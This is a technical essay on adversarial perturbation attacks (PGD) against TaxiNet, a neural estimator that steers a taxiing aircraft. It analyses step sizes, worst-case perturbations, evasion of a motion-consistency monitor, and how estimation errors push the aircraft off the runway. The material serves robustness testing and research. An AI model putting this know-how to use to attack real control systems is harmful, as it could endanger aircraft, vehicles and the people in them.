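For an estimator with one output, the linear worst case is a sum that is quick to compute. With several outputs, the attacker has to compromise, because the perturbation signs that are best for one output are usually wrong for another. Goodfellow and colleagues make this point about classifiers, where a single perturbation normally can't align with the weights of every label.

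Suppose that brightening any one of TaxiNet's 128 pixels raises the cross-track estimate by 0.05 m per unit of brightness. It also raises the heading estimate by 0.05° per unit for half of the pixels and lowers it by the same amount for the other half. Brightening every pixel by 0.021 then raises the cross-track estimate by 0.134 m and does not change the heading estimate. Brightening the first half by 0.021 and darkening the second half by 0.021 raises the heading estimate by 0.134° and does not change the cross-track estimate. Each shift is the largest possible for its output when no pixel changes by more than 0.021, but no single perturbation achieves both. Calculating the two limits separately and combining them would therefore overestimate what an attacker can do.

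To make the error vector across all outputs as long as possible, the attacker must maximise ‖JΔ‖² in the linear approximation. This function is convex, so along any straight line through the cube it is highest at one of the ends. Some corner of the cube must therefore give the maximum, but 128 pixels give 2¹²⁸ corners, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which is too many to check one by one.

Balda and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. They also relate it to a well-known problem called MaxCut. With ρᵢ = ±1 for the sign of pixel i, and Jᵢ for the column of the Jacobian that holds that pixel's slopes, the squared length is

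ε² · Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢρⱼ(Jᵢ · Jⱼ).

Each pair of pixels adds to the total or subtracts from it, depending on whether the two have the same sign. Choosing the signs is similar to MaxCut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. Balda and colleagues use a greedy method. They sort the pixels by the length of their columns, give the first a plus sign, and then choose each later sign so that the pixel lengthens the error built up so far. This method is fast but may miss the best corner. On a network that compresses and rebuilds images of handwritten digits, it was still competitive with attacks that took many steps.

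NP-hardness is less of an obstacle for an estimator like TaxiNet than it sounds, because the difficulty comes from the number of outputs, not the number of pixels. *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints* (2019) proves that when the number of outputs is fixed, the time needed grows only as a power of the number of inputs. The proof also covers a cost with an added linear term, which appears when the attacker measures the error from the true state or another reference instead of the clean estimate.

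*The Rank-Collapse Principle for Quadratic Optimization* (2026) describes an especially fast method for two outputs. It treats the two estimates as the axes of a plane and considers each direction in which the attack could push them. For a given direction, each pixel's best sign depends on whether its two slopes, taken as a vector, point with that direction or against it. As the direction turns through half a circle, each pixel changes sign exactly once, so only 128 different sign patterns occur, apart from their mirror images. One of these patterns must produce the largest error. Sorting the angles at which the pixels change sign takes most of the time, and the total grows as n log n for n pixels.

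So the search is hard only for networks with many outputs, such as the image encoders in some planning systems. These results apply only to the linear approximation. On a real network, PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the cube, even with a single output.

### Metres against degrees

A squared distance that includes both metres and degrees needs an exchange rate. With p for the cross-track position and θ for the heading, the cost is

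D = (p̂ − p\*)² + λ(θ̂ − θ\*)²,

where λ sets how much an error in heading counts. Leaving λ out does not avoid the choice. It amounts to setting λ = 1 in whatever units the programmer happened to use.

For the two groups of pixels above, suppose that the clean estimate is 0 m and 0°, the target is 4 m and 10°, and λ = 1. Brightening the first group raises both estimates, so the attacker brightens it in any case. Brightening the second group would move the cross-track estimate towards its target with a strength of 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, but move the heading estimate away from its target with a strength of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The heading term is larger, so the attacker darkens these 64 pixels. The result is a heading error of 0.134° with no cross-track error.

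If the programmer had used radians, the heading gap would be 0.175 and the slope 0.00087, for a strength of 0.00015, far less than that of the cross-track gap. The same attacker, with the same target and budget, would then brighten all 128 pixels and get a cross-track error of 0.134 m with no heading error. Switching from degrees to radians has the same effect as dividing λ by about 3,300.

An attacker who knows the controller can use its gains to weigh position error against heading error. TaxiNet's steering command is −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂, with the heading in degrees, so an error of 1 m affects the steering as much as an error of about 1.7°. The attacker can also target the steering command directly. This combines the two outputs into one, and for a linear estimator the worst case is again a simple sum. In the example, the largest possible change in the command is 0.10°, which the attack with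 λ = 1 in radians happens to achieve. The attack in degrees would change the command by only 0.06°. If the command is capped, the sum applies only below the cap.

A single combined number is less useful when the outputs control different things. *UniAda* (2026) attacks end-to-end driving networks that output a steering angle and an acceleration, and treats the attack as a multi-objective problem. It notes that attacks on regression networks usually count as successful when the prediction changes by more than a preset threshold. With two outputs, the tester must choose a threshold for each, and so must again decide how much error in one is as bad as a given error in the other.

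### History of the method

PGD attacks grew out of research on image classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the single step of size ε in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues took repeated steps of one grey level, clipped the image after each one, and called this the basic iterative method. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started the search from many random points in the cube and used the name projected gradient descent, which was already standard in optimisation. They argued that it was the strongest attack possible with gradients alone. Nguyen and Raff extended these methods to regression in 2018, as did Balda and colleagues, and Meng and colleagues added regression targets in 2019. Researchers now use the name PGD loosely. For example, Rober and colleagues cite the 2017 paper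 for their attack but start at Δ = 0, as in the 2016 method.

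## Step size and number of iterations

In PGD, the attacker chooses the step size α, which is how far each pixel moves in one iteration, and the number of iterations n. Together they determine how much of the budget the search can use and how close it can get to a chosen target. A bad choice can make a vulnerable estimator look robust. Rober and colleagues do not give values for α or n in the first version of GUARDIAN, so readers cannot judge how close their attack on TaxiNet came to the worst case. The attack still took the aircraft off the runway, but if it had failed, readers could not have told whether the network was robust or the search was too weak.

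### How far the search can travel

One iteration moves a pixel by at most α. If the search starts from zero, no entry of the perturbation can exceed nα after n iterations, so the attacker can use the full budget only if

nα ≥ ε.

With a budget of ε = 0.021 and a step size of α = 0.005, four iterations can perturb the input by at most 0.020, so the attacker needs a fifth to use the full budget. Two iterations reach at most 0.010 and give the same result as an attack with a budget of 0.010.

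A random start makes the journey longer. A pixel may begin at −ε when the attack needs it at ε, so crossing the whole cube takes

nα ≥ 2ε.

If the attacker uses a random start but allows only nα = ε, half of the pixels reach the correct limit, and the average pixel ends up three quarters of the way from zero to the limit. On the linear 128-pixel estimator, whose weights all have magnitude 0.05 m, the expected shift falls from 13.4 cm to 10.1 cm. A zero start is therefore stronger when iterations are scarce, as long as the gradient at zero isn't zero.

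Both conditions are minimums, because they assume that a pixel moves in the same direction throughout. On a real network, the sign of a pixel's gradient can change as the image changes, and each step back cancels a step forward. A pixel that steps back twice in ten iterations ends at most 6α from where it began. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* measures how much the direction varies by taking the cosine similarity between gradients at successive PGD steps, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Early in the search, the average was 0.76 for one image classifier and 0.20 for another, although the two differed only in the size of the perturbations used in training. The attack in that study took 20 steps of ε/4, which could cover five times the budget and so left plenty of room for changes of direction.

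When PGD attacks an ordinary classifier, a tester can easily miss that the search has fallen short. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, let PGD change only a random subset of each image's entries. Under an l-infinity budget of ε, the success rate depended on ε multiplied by the share of entries that the attacker could change, so halving ε weakened the attack about as much as withholding half of the entries. On a standard image classifier, success dropped sharply only when the attacker could change less than about a tenth of the entries. A search that used a third of its budget might therefore still fool that classifier on most images, and the tester would have no reason to suspect a mistake. On a roughly linear state estimator, however, the same search would produce only about a third of the error that the full budget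 allows.

### Steps that are too large

When the step size α equals the perturbation bound ε, the number of iterations n is 1, and the initial perturbation is zero, PGD is the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. This is the best attack on a linear estimator with one output and a distant target. On a real network, the gradient at the clean image only roughly approximates the gradient at the corner of the allowed perturbation range, where the single step ends.

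Taking more steps of this size, or larger steps, is a crude way to correct for that. Once α is 2ε or more, each step moves a pixel to one of its two limits, wherever it was before. The search then computes gradients only at corners, and a pixel whose gradient changes sign must cross the whole interval. If many gradients change sign together, the search can jump between two distant corners indefinitely without improving.

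Smaller steps also restrict the search, though less severely. From a zero start with α = ε/4, each pixel can take only nine values, from −ε to ε in steps of ε/4. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) study the consequences in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Each perturbation depends only on the previous one, so a search that returns to a point it has visited will repeat the same loop forever. Because the number of points is finite, the search must eventually return to one. For 128 pixels there are about 10¹²² points, so this guarantee is useless in practice, but loops usually appear far sooner.

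### Cycling around a target

Suppose the attacker wants to shift the 128-pixel estimate by exactly 0.05 m, which is within the 0.1344 m that the budget allows. With α = ε/4, each step moves the estimate by 0.0336 m. The first step falls short of the target, the second overshoots it, and the third returns the estimate to where it was after the first. The table shows the shift in metres after each of the first five iterations, for four step sizes.

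| Step size | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2ε | 0.1344 | −0.1344 | 0.1344 | −0.1344 | 0.1344 |
| ε | 0.1344 | 0 | 0.1344 | 0 | 0.1344 |
| ε/4 | 0.0336 | 0.0672 | 0.0336 | 0.0672 | 0.0336 |
| ε/8 | 0.0168 | 0.0336 | 0.0504 | 0.0336 | 0.0504 |

None of these searches converges. With α = ε/4 the estimate cycles between 0.0336 and 0.0672, and with α = ε/8 between 0.0336 and 0.0504. With α = ε the attack ends either 8.4 cm beyond the target or at the clean estimate, 5 cm short of the target, so it never ends closer to the target than it started.

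The last perturbation therefore depends on whether n is odd or even. With α = ε/8, the attack misses the target by 0.4 mm after three iterations and by 16.4 mm after four. Raising n from 99 to 100 likewise makes the result worse. The rule in GUARDIAN returns the last perturbation, so it has this weakness whenever the target is within reach.

One remedy is to keep the best perturbation found so far. This adds little computation, because each iteration already computes the estimate for the current perturbation, and only the final perturbation needs an extra run of the network. In the example, one of the two points in the cycle must lie within half a step of the target, or 1.7 cm for α = ε/4 and 0.8 cm for α = ε/8.

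Another remedy is to shrink the step. If the attacker starts with ε/4 and halves the step when the estimate passes the target, the third iteration moves the estimate back from 0.0672 to 0.0504. Shrinking too early causes a different problem. When the step size varies, the reach condition applies to the sum of the steps, so from a zero start

α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ ≥ ε.

An attacker who starts with a step size of ε/4 and halves it at every iteration can move a pixel by at most ε/2, no matter how many iterations the attack runs.

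In attacks on classifiers, Doldo and colleagues found cycles only on the surface of the cube, where at least one pixel is at its limit. In their typical case, clipping holds one pixel at its limit while the search keeps stepping back and forth across the best value for another, which lies between two points one step apart. They suspect that they saw no cycles in the interior because almost all of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies near its surface. In the estimator example with α = ε/4, by contrast, no pixel ever uses more than half its budget. This is because an attacker with a nearby target has to stop partway, whereas the classifier attacks pushed the loss as high as it would go.

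An attacker who doesn't mind overshooting can avoid the problem by choosing a target far out of reach. The one-sided cost that Meng and colleagues used also avoids it. With α = ε/4, the search would stop at 0.0672 m after two iterations.

### Experiments with the step size

Rajhans and Khawarev tested the step size directly after ten-step PGD did less damage than the one-step attack in their main experiments on a small neural network that detects network intrusions. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.30, the network's accuracy was 0.733 under ten-step PGD and 0.692 under the one-step attack. Ten-step PGD refines the one-step attack, so it ought to do at least as much damage.

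They then ran ten-step PGD with five step sizes. The table gives the average accuracy on UNSW-NB15, their main set of network-traffic records, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The middle columns show the reach condition applied to the nine nonzero budgets they averaged over, assuming each search began at the clean input.

| Attack | Farthest an entry can move | Budgets it can use in full | Average accuracy |
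|---|---|---|---|
| One step of ε | ε | 9 of 9 | 0.713 |
| Ten steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0.776 |
| Ten steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 0.761 |
| Ten steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 0.724 |
| Ten steps of 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 0.679 |
| Ten steps of 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 0.674 |

PGD overtakes the one-step attack at the first step size large enough for it to use every perturbation budget in full. At the smallest step size, the attack has almost no effect. The network's accuracy is 0.776, about the same as its 0.774 on clean data in the main experiments, although the two figures come from different test samples.

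Ten steps of 0.01 can move an entry by at most 0.10. That is enough to reach the limit at ε = 0.033, where clipping puts any entry that overshoots exactly at the limit, but it is only a third of the budget at ε = 0.30. PGD is therefore at full strength for the small budgets and too weak for the large ones. Rajhans and Khawarev's explanation of their result wrongly reverses this. They argue that at ε = 0.033 the steps would overshoot the limit, so clipping keeps the search from ever reaching it, while at ε = 0.30 the steps add up to the full budget. They also attribute the effect to data rescaled by its standard deviation, but the reach condition holds for any data.

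They recommend setting α = ε/n separately for each budget. This only just satisfies the reach condition, so a pixel that steps back even once ends short of its limit. A larger step would be safer. In their test, steps of 0.10 did slightly better than 0.05, even though 0.10 is three times the smallest budget. The difference of 0.005 comes from single runs and may be noise, but the larger steps clearly did no serious harm.

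Research on image classifiers had already shown how much the step size matters. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, for 1,000 iterations each. The loss levelled off after a few iterations for all but the smallest step sizes, which did not end with a better result. They concluded that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

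Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the search. It starts with steps of 2ε, which explore the cube of allowed perturbations quickly, and checks its progress at set points. With 100 iterations, the first check comes after 22, and later checks come closer together. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, the method halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not reduced at that check. Each update also carries over part of the previous one, which is called momentum. The attacker only has to choose the number of iterations.

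Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions, which used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. With the usual loss for classifiers, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. The advantage was small on average, with accuracy under attack of 54.00% for Auto-PGD and 54.84% for ε/4 with momentum, the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest.

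Doldo and colleagues later got the opposite result. Fixed steps of ε/4 without momentum did better than Auto-PGD on five of seven models trained to resist attack. Four of those five models were 7 to 12 percentage points more accurate under Auto-PGD than under the fixed-step attack, so Auto-PGD failed on many images where the simpler attack succeeded. The difference on the fifth was only 0.2 points. Auto-PGD did better on the other two models, by 0.5 and 1.2 points.

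Gaps of 7 to 12 points are hard to reconcile with the earlier study's average of less than one point. Doldo and colleagues used the published Auto-PGD code without adjusting it, and suggest that it performs worse on newer network designs. A difference in set-up could also explain the gaps. Both studies support ε/4 as a sensible default step for image classifiers. Neither tested an estimator, where shrinking the step also stops the cycling around a nearby target.

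### How many iterations are enough

Doldo and colleagues note that guidance on testing classifiers has recommended at least 1,000 iterations per image since about 2018. At that rate, attacking a control loop that processes ten images a second would take 300,000 iterations for a 30-second taxi run, and a study may need hundreds of runs.

An attack can save computation by storing a short code for each perturbation and stopping as soon as one repeats. In a test on twelve image classifiers trained to resist attack, with α = ε/4 and a limit of 1,000 iterations, accuracy under attack was identical with and without early stopping. The number of iterations fell by about 90% or more for eight of the models, and by 42% and 46% for two others. It fell by less than 2% for the last two, both trained on the same dataset of small images, because most of the unsuccessful searches never repeated a perturbation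 within the limit.

Successful attacks were much quicker. On eleven of the twelve models, half of these attacks took at most three iterations, and on the twelfth, half took at most two.

The three-iteration figure for classifiers does not apply to estimators. An attack on a classifier is finished once the label changes, and with α = ε/4 no pixel can have used more than three quarters of its budget after three steps. An estimate has no label change to mark the end of the attack, and further steps can increase the error. On the linear 128-pixel estimator, three steps towards a distant target shift the estimate by 10.1 cm, and a fourth brings the shift to its maximum of 13.4 cm. On a real network, the error can keep growing even after every pixel has had enough steps to reach its limit, because the gradient changes and some pixels reverse direction. A tester who counts any error above, say,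 1.5 m as a success can stop at that threshold, but will not learn how much larger the error could have been.

Stopping when the search repeats a perturbation still works for attacks on estimators, because it depends only on the update rule. After a repeat, the search cycles through perturbations it has already tried, so more iterations cannot find a better one. The attacker has to save the best perturbation along the way, since the search may stop at a worse one.

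*Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded every step of 20-step attacks on small classifiers of clothing images. Most attacks on a network with ordinary training succeeded at the first update. The average loss levelled off before step 20 on every network, which suggests that further iterations would have added little. The study also warns against judging robustness by the loss curve, citing two networks trained against PGD. Their curves were similar at ε = 0.1, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies under attack were 8% and 68% at ε = 0.2. The different ε values weaken this comparison, because at ε = 0.1 the networks' accuracies were also similar, at 73% and 75%.

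The curve of cost against iteration is more informative when the estimator uses squared distance as its cost, because the cost is then the square of the error the attacker cares about. A flat curve still shows only that this search has stalled, and a search from another starting point might get further.

### Restarts

A tester can run PGD from several random points in the cube and keep the best result. The starting points must be random because every run from zero would be identical. Each run must also be long enough to cross the cube. If the tester splits 20 iterations into four runs of five, the step size must be at least 0.4ε to cover the cube's width of 2ε.

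Extra runs seem to achieve little on classifiers. Doldo and colleagues restarted the search from a new random point whenever it began to cycle, up to a total of 500 iterations per image. Compared with stopping at the first cycle, this lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points across seven models. On one model, it lowered accuracy by 0.25 points but took twelve times as many iterations on the images that stayed correctly classified.

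Restarts can matter more for an untargeted attack on an estimator, because the random start determines whether the estimate moves left or right. An attacker who wants it to move right has a 1 in 2 chance of success with one run and a 31 in 32 chance with five. A targeted attack sets the direction in a single run, so restarts are an inefficient way to control it. They are more useful on a strongly curved network, where two searches with the same target may get stuck at different errors.

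### Gradients that mislead

More iterations and restarts do not help much if the gradients are useless. Croce and Hein demonstrate this on a published image classifier. The network was so confident that floating-point rounding turned almost every entry of the gradient into exactly zero, so PGD had no direction to follow and the network seemed robust. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant restored the gradients without changing any of its decisions, and the same attack then fooled the network on many more images.

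This failure comes from the loss function that attacks on classifiers normally use. A squared distance in metres avoids it, but estimators can lose their gradients in other ways. If engineers clip the output to a plausible range, such as 10 m either side of the centreline, the gradient is zero whenever the network's raw output falls outside that range. Many networks also contain units that output zero for every negative input, and no gradient passes through a unit while its input is negative.

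TaxiNet's preprocessing is another possible cause. Julian and colleagues shrank the camera image by averaging only the brightest points in each block. A slightly darker point doesn't affect the average, so its gradient is zero, even though the attacker could brighten it enough to be included. These zero gradients would hinder an attack on the full camera image and might make the preprocessing look like a better defence than it is. An attack on the 128 pixels that enter the network avoids them.

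Rajhans and Khawarev found that extra iterations help little when an attack has almost no gradient to follow. A phishing classifier had seemed robust to their gradient-estimating attack because it consists of decision trees, so its output stays constant over whole regions of inputs and jumps at their borders. Increasing the attack's steps from 20 to 200 left the classifier's average accuracy at 0.920. The same increase lowered accuracy from 0.843 to 0.820 on a model that averages many trees and so changes more gradually.

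A tester can check for this problem by counting the zeros in the gradient, or by comparing PGD with a search that doesn't use gradients. If random search finds a larger error than PGD within the same budget, the PGD result is not close to the worst case. Croce and Hein built this check into AutoAttack, which combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks, one of them a random search. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from published papers, most of them presented as robust. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported for all but two of the classifiers, and more than 10% lower for 13 of them.

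Misleading gradients also affect which step size works best. Most of the models on which Auto-PGD did worse than a fixed step had this problem, and on those models the extreme step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein do not treat this as a reason to use such large steps in general. A tester who finds that the largest step works best should probably suspect the gradients first.

### Computing within one control period

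Each PGD iteration requires one forward pass through the network, to get the estimate, and one backward pass, to get the gradient. If the two passes together take τ seconds, then R runs of n iterations take about

R · n · τ seconds.

In the taxi problem, a new image arrives every 0.1 s. If the time per iteration, τ, were 1 ms, the attacker could run at most 100 iterations, or five runs of 20. If τ were 20 ms because the network was slower, the attacker could run only five iterations, and a search from zero would need steps of at least ε/5 to use the full budget. The attacker actually has less than 0.1 s, because it must also read the image and pass on the altered version in time for the controller to use it.

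Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle for the small TaxiNet, which has 128 inputs and three small hidden layers, but it could be for the 24-layer version, which takes 216,000 numbers per image. An attacker short of time could start from the previous image's perturbation, since the aircraft moves only half a metre between images and the two views are similar. Pixels that need the opposite perturbation would then have to cross the whole allowed interval, as they might after a random start.

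In a simulation, these limits apply only if the researchers enforce them, because the simulation can pause while the attack runs. Pausing is appropriate for a worst-case test, where 1,000 iterations per image are reasonable if they find a larger error. To show that the attack is feasible on a moving aircraft, a study would also have to report n, τ and the hardware.

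## How a false estimate moves the system

A controller drives the estimated state to the goal, so an error in the estimate changes where the machine ends up. If TaxiNet always estimates that the aircraft is 2 m further right than it is, the steering returns to zero only when the aircraft is rolling 2 m to the left of the centreline.

This can happen without an attacker. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* describes a stretch of simulated runway where TaxiNet mistook a side marking for the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking in the image with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft completed the run from the same starting point. It also completed the run at night, when the marking was too dark to see.

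### A loop with one number

The basic effects already appear in a system whose state is a single number x, the distance in metres from a line that the machine should follow. Assume that the machine can move sideways directly, unlike an aircraft, which has to turn first. Every T seconds the controller commands a sideways speed of −k times the estimate. With eₜ for the estimation error, the estimate is xₜ + eₜ, so

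xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − kT(xₜ + eₜ).

The product kT is the share of the estimated distance that the controller removes in one step. Suppose that 0 < kT ≤ 1 and that the error never exceeds a bound E in either direction. E has to cover both the network's ordinary errors and whatever the attacker adds.

A machine that starts within E of the line then stays within E of it, whatever sequence of errors the attacker chooses. To see why, rearrange the equation:

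xₜ₊₁ = (1 − kT) · xₜ + kT · (−eₜ)

The two weights are never negative and add up to one, so the new position is a weighted average of the old position and −eₜ. Both lie between −E and E, so the new position does too, and so does every later one. If the machine starts farther out, its distance beyond E shrinks by at least a fraction kT at each step.

For example, let kT = 0.1 and let the error be −0.5 m at every step. A machine that starts on the line moves 5 cm in the first step and 4.5 cm in the second, and its position after t steps is

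xₜ = 0.5 · (1 − 0.9ᵗ).

That gives 0.33 m after ten steps and 0.48 m after thirty. The position approaches 0.5 m but never passes it, so no limit smaller than E is correct. Control engineers call the largest deviation per unit of bounded error, over all possible error sequences, the peak gain, which is exactly 1 in this loop.

The limit does not depend on k. A gentler controller with kT = 0.05 slows the attack down, to 0.20 m after ten steps, but the machine still approaches 0.5 m. Gentler control also leaves the machine more exposed to ordinary disturbances. If wind or a worn wheel pushes it by up to D metres per step, the limit becomes

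E + D/(kT).

A push of 2 cm per step adds 0.2 m when kT = 0.1 and 0.4 m when kT = 0.05. Dean and colleagues use the general form of this bound for linear systems, in which the deviation is at most its value with perfect estimates plus a gain times the largest perception error. The gain can exceed 1 in loops that overshoot, where an attacker can time the errors to make the oscillation grow.

### Shifted goals and pinned estimates

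In the example above, the attacker added the same offset to every estimate. Feedback still corrects disturbances under such an attack. If a gust pushes the machine away from 0.5 m, the estimate changes by the same amount, and the controller returns the machine to the same wrong position.

An attacker can instead pin the estimate to one false value c, whatever the true state. The command then no longer depends on where the machine is:

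xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − kT · c

Holding the estimate at c cuts the feedback. With c = −0.5 m and kT = 0.1, the machine moves 5 cm at every step and does not slow down as it leaves the line. As the gap between the true position and c grows, the attacker needs a larger error to hold the estimate there. Once the gap exceeds E, the attacker can only keep the estimate E below the true position, a constant offset of −E. Feedback then resumes around a goal shifted by E, and the machine approaches that goal more and more slowly.

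The table compares the two attacks for E = 2 m and kT = 0.1. It gives the true position in metres.

| Step | Constant offset of −2 m | Estimate pinned to −0.5 m while possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1.76 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 1.92 | 1.50 |
| 40 | 1.97 | 1.83 |
| 60 | 2.00 | 1.98 |

At step 30, when the machine is 1.5 m from the line and the gap is 2 m, the attacker can no longer keep the estimate pinned. Both attacks drive the machine toward the same limit, but the full offset keeps it farther from the line throughout, so an attacker who cares only about distance has no reason to pin the estimate in this loop.

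The estimate behaves differently under the two attacks, however. Under the constant offset, it starts at −2 m and settles at zero, as it would after a successful correction. Under the other attack, it stays at −0.5 m for thirty steps while the controller keeps steering, and a monitor with a model of the motion could detect that the steering has no effect on the estimate.

The attacker can avoid this by holding the estimate at the goal. The controller then makes no corrections, so disturbances or an existing heading error move the machine. An aircraft that points 2° away from the centreline drifts sideways at 0.17 m/s and would take nearly a minute to reach the runway's edge 10 m away. By then the attacker would have to hide almost 10 m of cross-track error.

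PGD with a fixed target x\* can produce either attack. When the perturbation budget is large enough to move the estimate to the target, PGD holds it there. Otherwise, PGD moves the estimate as far towards the target as it can, which produces an offset. On a real network, this offset varies because the distance PGD can move the estimate changes from image to image.

### Errors that change the command

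The controller passes on only the part of the error that changes its command. The taxi controller turns two estimates into one steering angle:

φ = −0.74 · p̂ − 0.44 · θ̂

Katz and colleagues do not state the units next to this equation, but *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) gives a version in radians, with gains of −0.013 and −0.44. Converting −0.74 from degrees to radians gives −0.013, so p̂ is in metres, and θ̂ and φ are in degrees.

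Suppose the network places the aircraft 2.2 m too far to the right and gets the heading wrong by 3.7°. If the heading error is to the left, the two errors contribute −1.63° and +1.63° to the steering. These cancel, so the steering is the same as with perfect estimates and the aircraft stays on its course for as long as the errors last. If the heading error is to the right, the contributions add up to −3.26°. An aircraft that was rolling along the centreline is then about 3.5 m to the left of it after ten seconds and settles 4.4 m to the left. Any measure that sums the squared errors has the same value in both cases.

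For constant errors eₚ and e_θ, the aircraft settles where the command is zero and the heading is straight, which is at

p = −(eₚ + 0.59 · e_θ).

The factor 0.59 is 0.44/0.74, so each degree of heading error shifts the path by 0.59 m. Lin and colleagues searched for the most damaging errors, letting each take any value within its own limit. Because both gains are negative, the worst errors always have the same sign and so push the steering the same way. A single perturbed image may not be able to produce both errors.

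Targeting the command itself, K(L(y + Δ)), avoids this problem because the search then uses none of its budget on errors that cancel. Julian and colleagues attacked TaxiNet this way, but instead of PGD they used a verification program to find the perturbation of each image that changed the rudder command the most.

The gains also determine which errors are dangerous. Doubling the heading gain doubles the shift per degree to 1.19 m. Doubling the cross-track gain halves it to 0.30 m, but the aircraft then turns back towards the line too sharply for the heading term to damp, and overshoots its resting position by about 9% instead of less than 1%. Lin and colleagues found both kinds of failure when they raised the gains too far. A high cross-track gain made the aircraft over-correct for a false position and leave the runway, while a high heading gain let it drift off even though the estimates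 showed it aligned with the centreline.

Average prediction error can therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in the loop. Codevilla, López and colleagues found this for driving networks in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018).

### Where the simple bound fails

The proof for the one-number loop assumes a single E for all states, but real networks are more accurate in some states than in others. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) notes that the errors of vision software, unlike the noise in control textbooks, can have strong biases that depend on the state. For example, TaxiNet's camera is on the right wing and has a narrower view of the runway when the aircraft is right of the centreline, and more starting states on that side lead off the runway.

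Suppose that the error limit grows with distance from the line, as E₀ + S · |x|. The same averaging argument then gives a limit of

E₀ / (1 − S),

provided that S is less than 1. With E₀ = 0.5 m, the limit is 1 m for S = 0.5 and 2.5 m for S = 0.8. At S = 1 there is no limit, because every metre of deviation allows another metre of error. The condition that Dean and colleagues place on their controllers, that the drift from an error must add a smaller error than the original, rules this out.

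Rober and colleagues give an example with the same kind of one-number loop. The position has to stay between −1 and 1, and the sensor's reading changes steeply with position near the upper end but gently near the lower end. They add a false offset of 0.1 to every reading. By their formulas, if the controller brings the estimate to 0.95, the true position is 0.93. If it brings the estimate to −0.95, the true position is −1.35, far outside the limits. The estimation error is about sixteen times as large in the second case.

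Actuator limits slow both the attack and the recovery. With steering capped at 12°, the taxiing aircraft has a minimum turning radius of 23.5 m, so even an estimate that keeps the wheels at full lock needs about 4.5 seconds, or 45 images, to take it from the centreline to the edge. An aircraft that points 30° outwards moves at least 3.2 m further outwards before it straightens up, and one that points 20° outwards moves at least 1.4 m. If an attack produces such a heading with less than that distance left to the edge, the aircraft will leave the runway even if every later estimate is perfect.

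The one-number machine stays where it is when nobody steers it. Other systems, such as a robot balancing on two wheels, move away from their goal unless the controller keeps acting. Suppose that any deviation grows by a share g per step on its own:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + g) · xₜ − kT(xₜ + eₜ)

If kT is larger than g and at most 1 + g, the limit is now

E · kT / (kT − g).

The limit is 2E for g = 0.05 and kT = 0.1, and it rises to 6E for kT = 0.06. If kT is no larger than g, there is no limit and the state can diverge. Gentle control only slowed the attack in the stable case, but here it makes the attack's final effect worse.

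An actuator limit makes this more dangerous. If the controller can move the state by at most 0.1 m per step, it can't counter growth of 5% per step once the state exceeds 2 m. With kT = 0.1, any E above 1 m lets an attacker push the state past 2 m. The attacker can then stop, because even accurate estimates won't let the controller bring the state back.

If a filter has memory, its error may have no fixed bound. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can replace every sensor reading but wants to avoid an alarm, which sounds when a reading differs too much from the filter's prediction. The paper proves that if the system does not return to rest by itself, the attacker can make the estimation error grow without limit while keeping every individual difference below the threshold. A vehicle that stays where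 it is left is such a system, so the result would apply to an aircraft's position on a runway. For an unstable system, the paper suggests adding a local controller, out of the attacker's reach, that stabilises the system using the true state. An attacker can't accumulate error in this way against TaxiNet, because it has no memory.

### The safety argument and its premises

The argument that small perturbations endanger a controlled machine has three premises:

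- Small changes to the measurement cause large estimation errors.
- Those errors reach the command.
- The safety margin is smaller than the deviation that results.

These conditions must all hold on the same run, at the states the machine passes through. Whether each one holds can vary between systems, so it helps to know what would refute it.

**Sensitivity of the estimate.** A failed PGD search does not refute the claim that perturbations within the budget can cause large estimation errors, because another search might succeed. Refuting it would take a proof that no such perturbation moves the estimate far at any state the machine may visit. For TaxiNet, the claim holds only for well-chosen perturbations. When Julian and colleagues drew 5,000 random perturbations for each image, with changes of up to 0.035 per pixel, and applied the one that changed the command the most, the aircraft never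 strayed more than 5 m from the centreline. Optimised perturbations of up to 0.028 per pixel took it off the taxiway.

The network was also easier to fool in the gaps between the dashes of the runway's centreline. When the researchers replayed one attack from different starting points, the aircraft reached the runway's edge only on runs that crossed the centreline in a gap.

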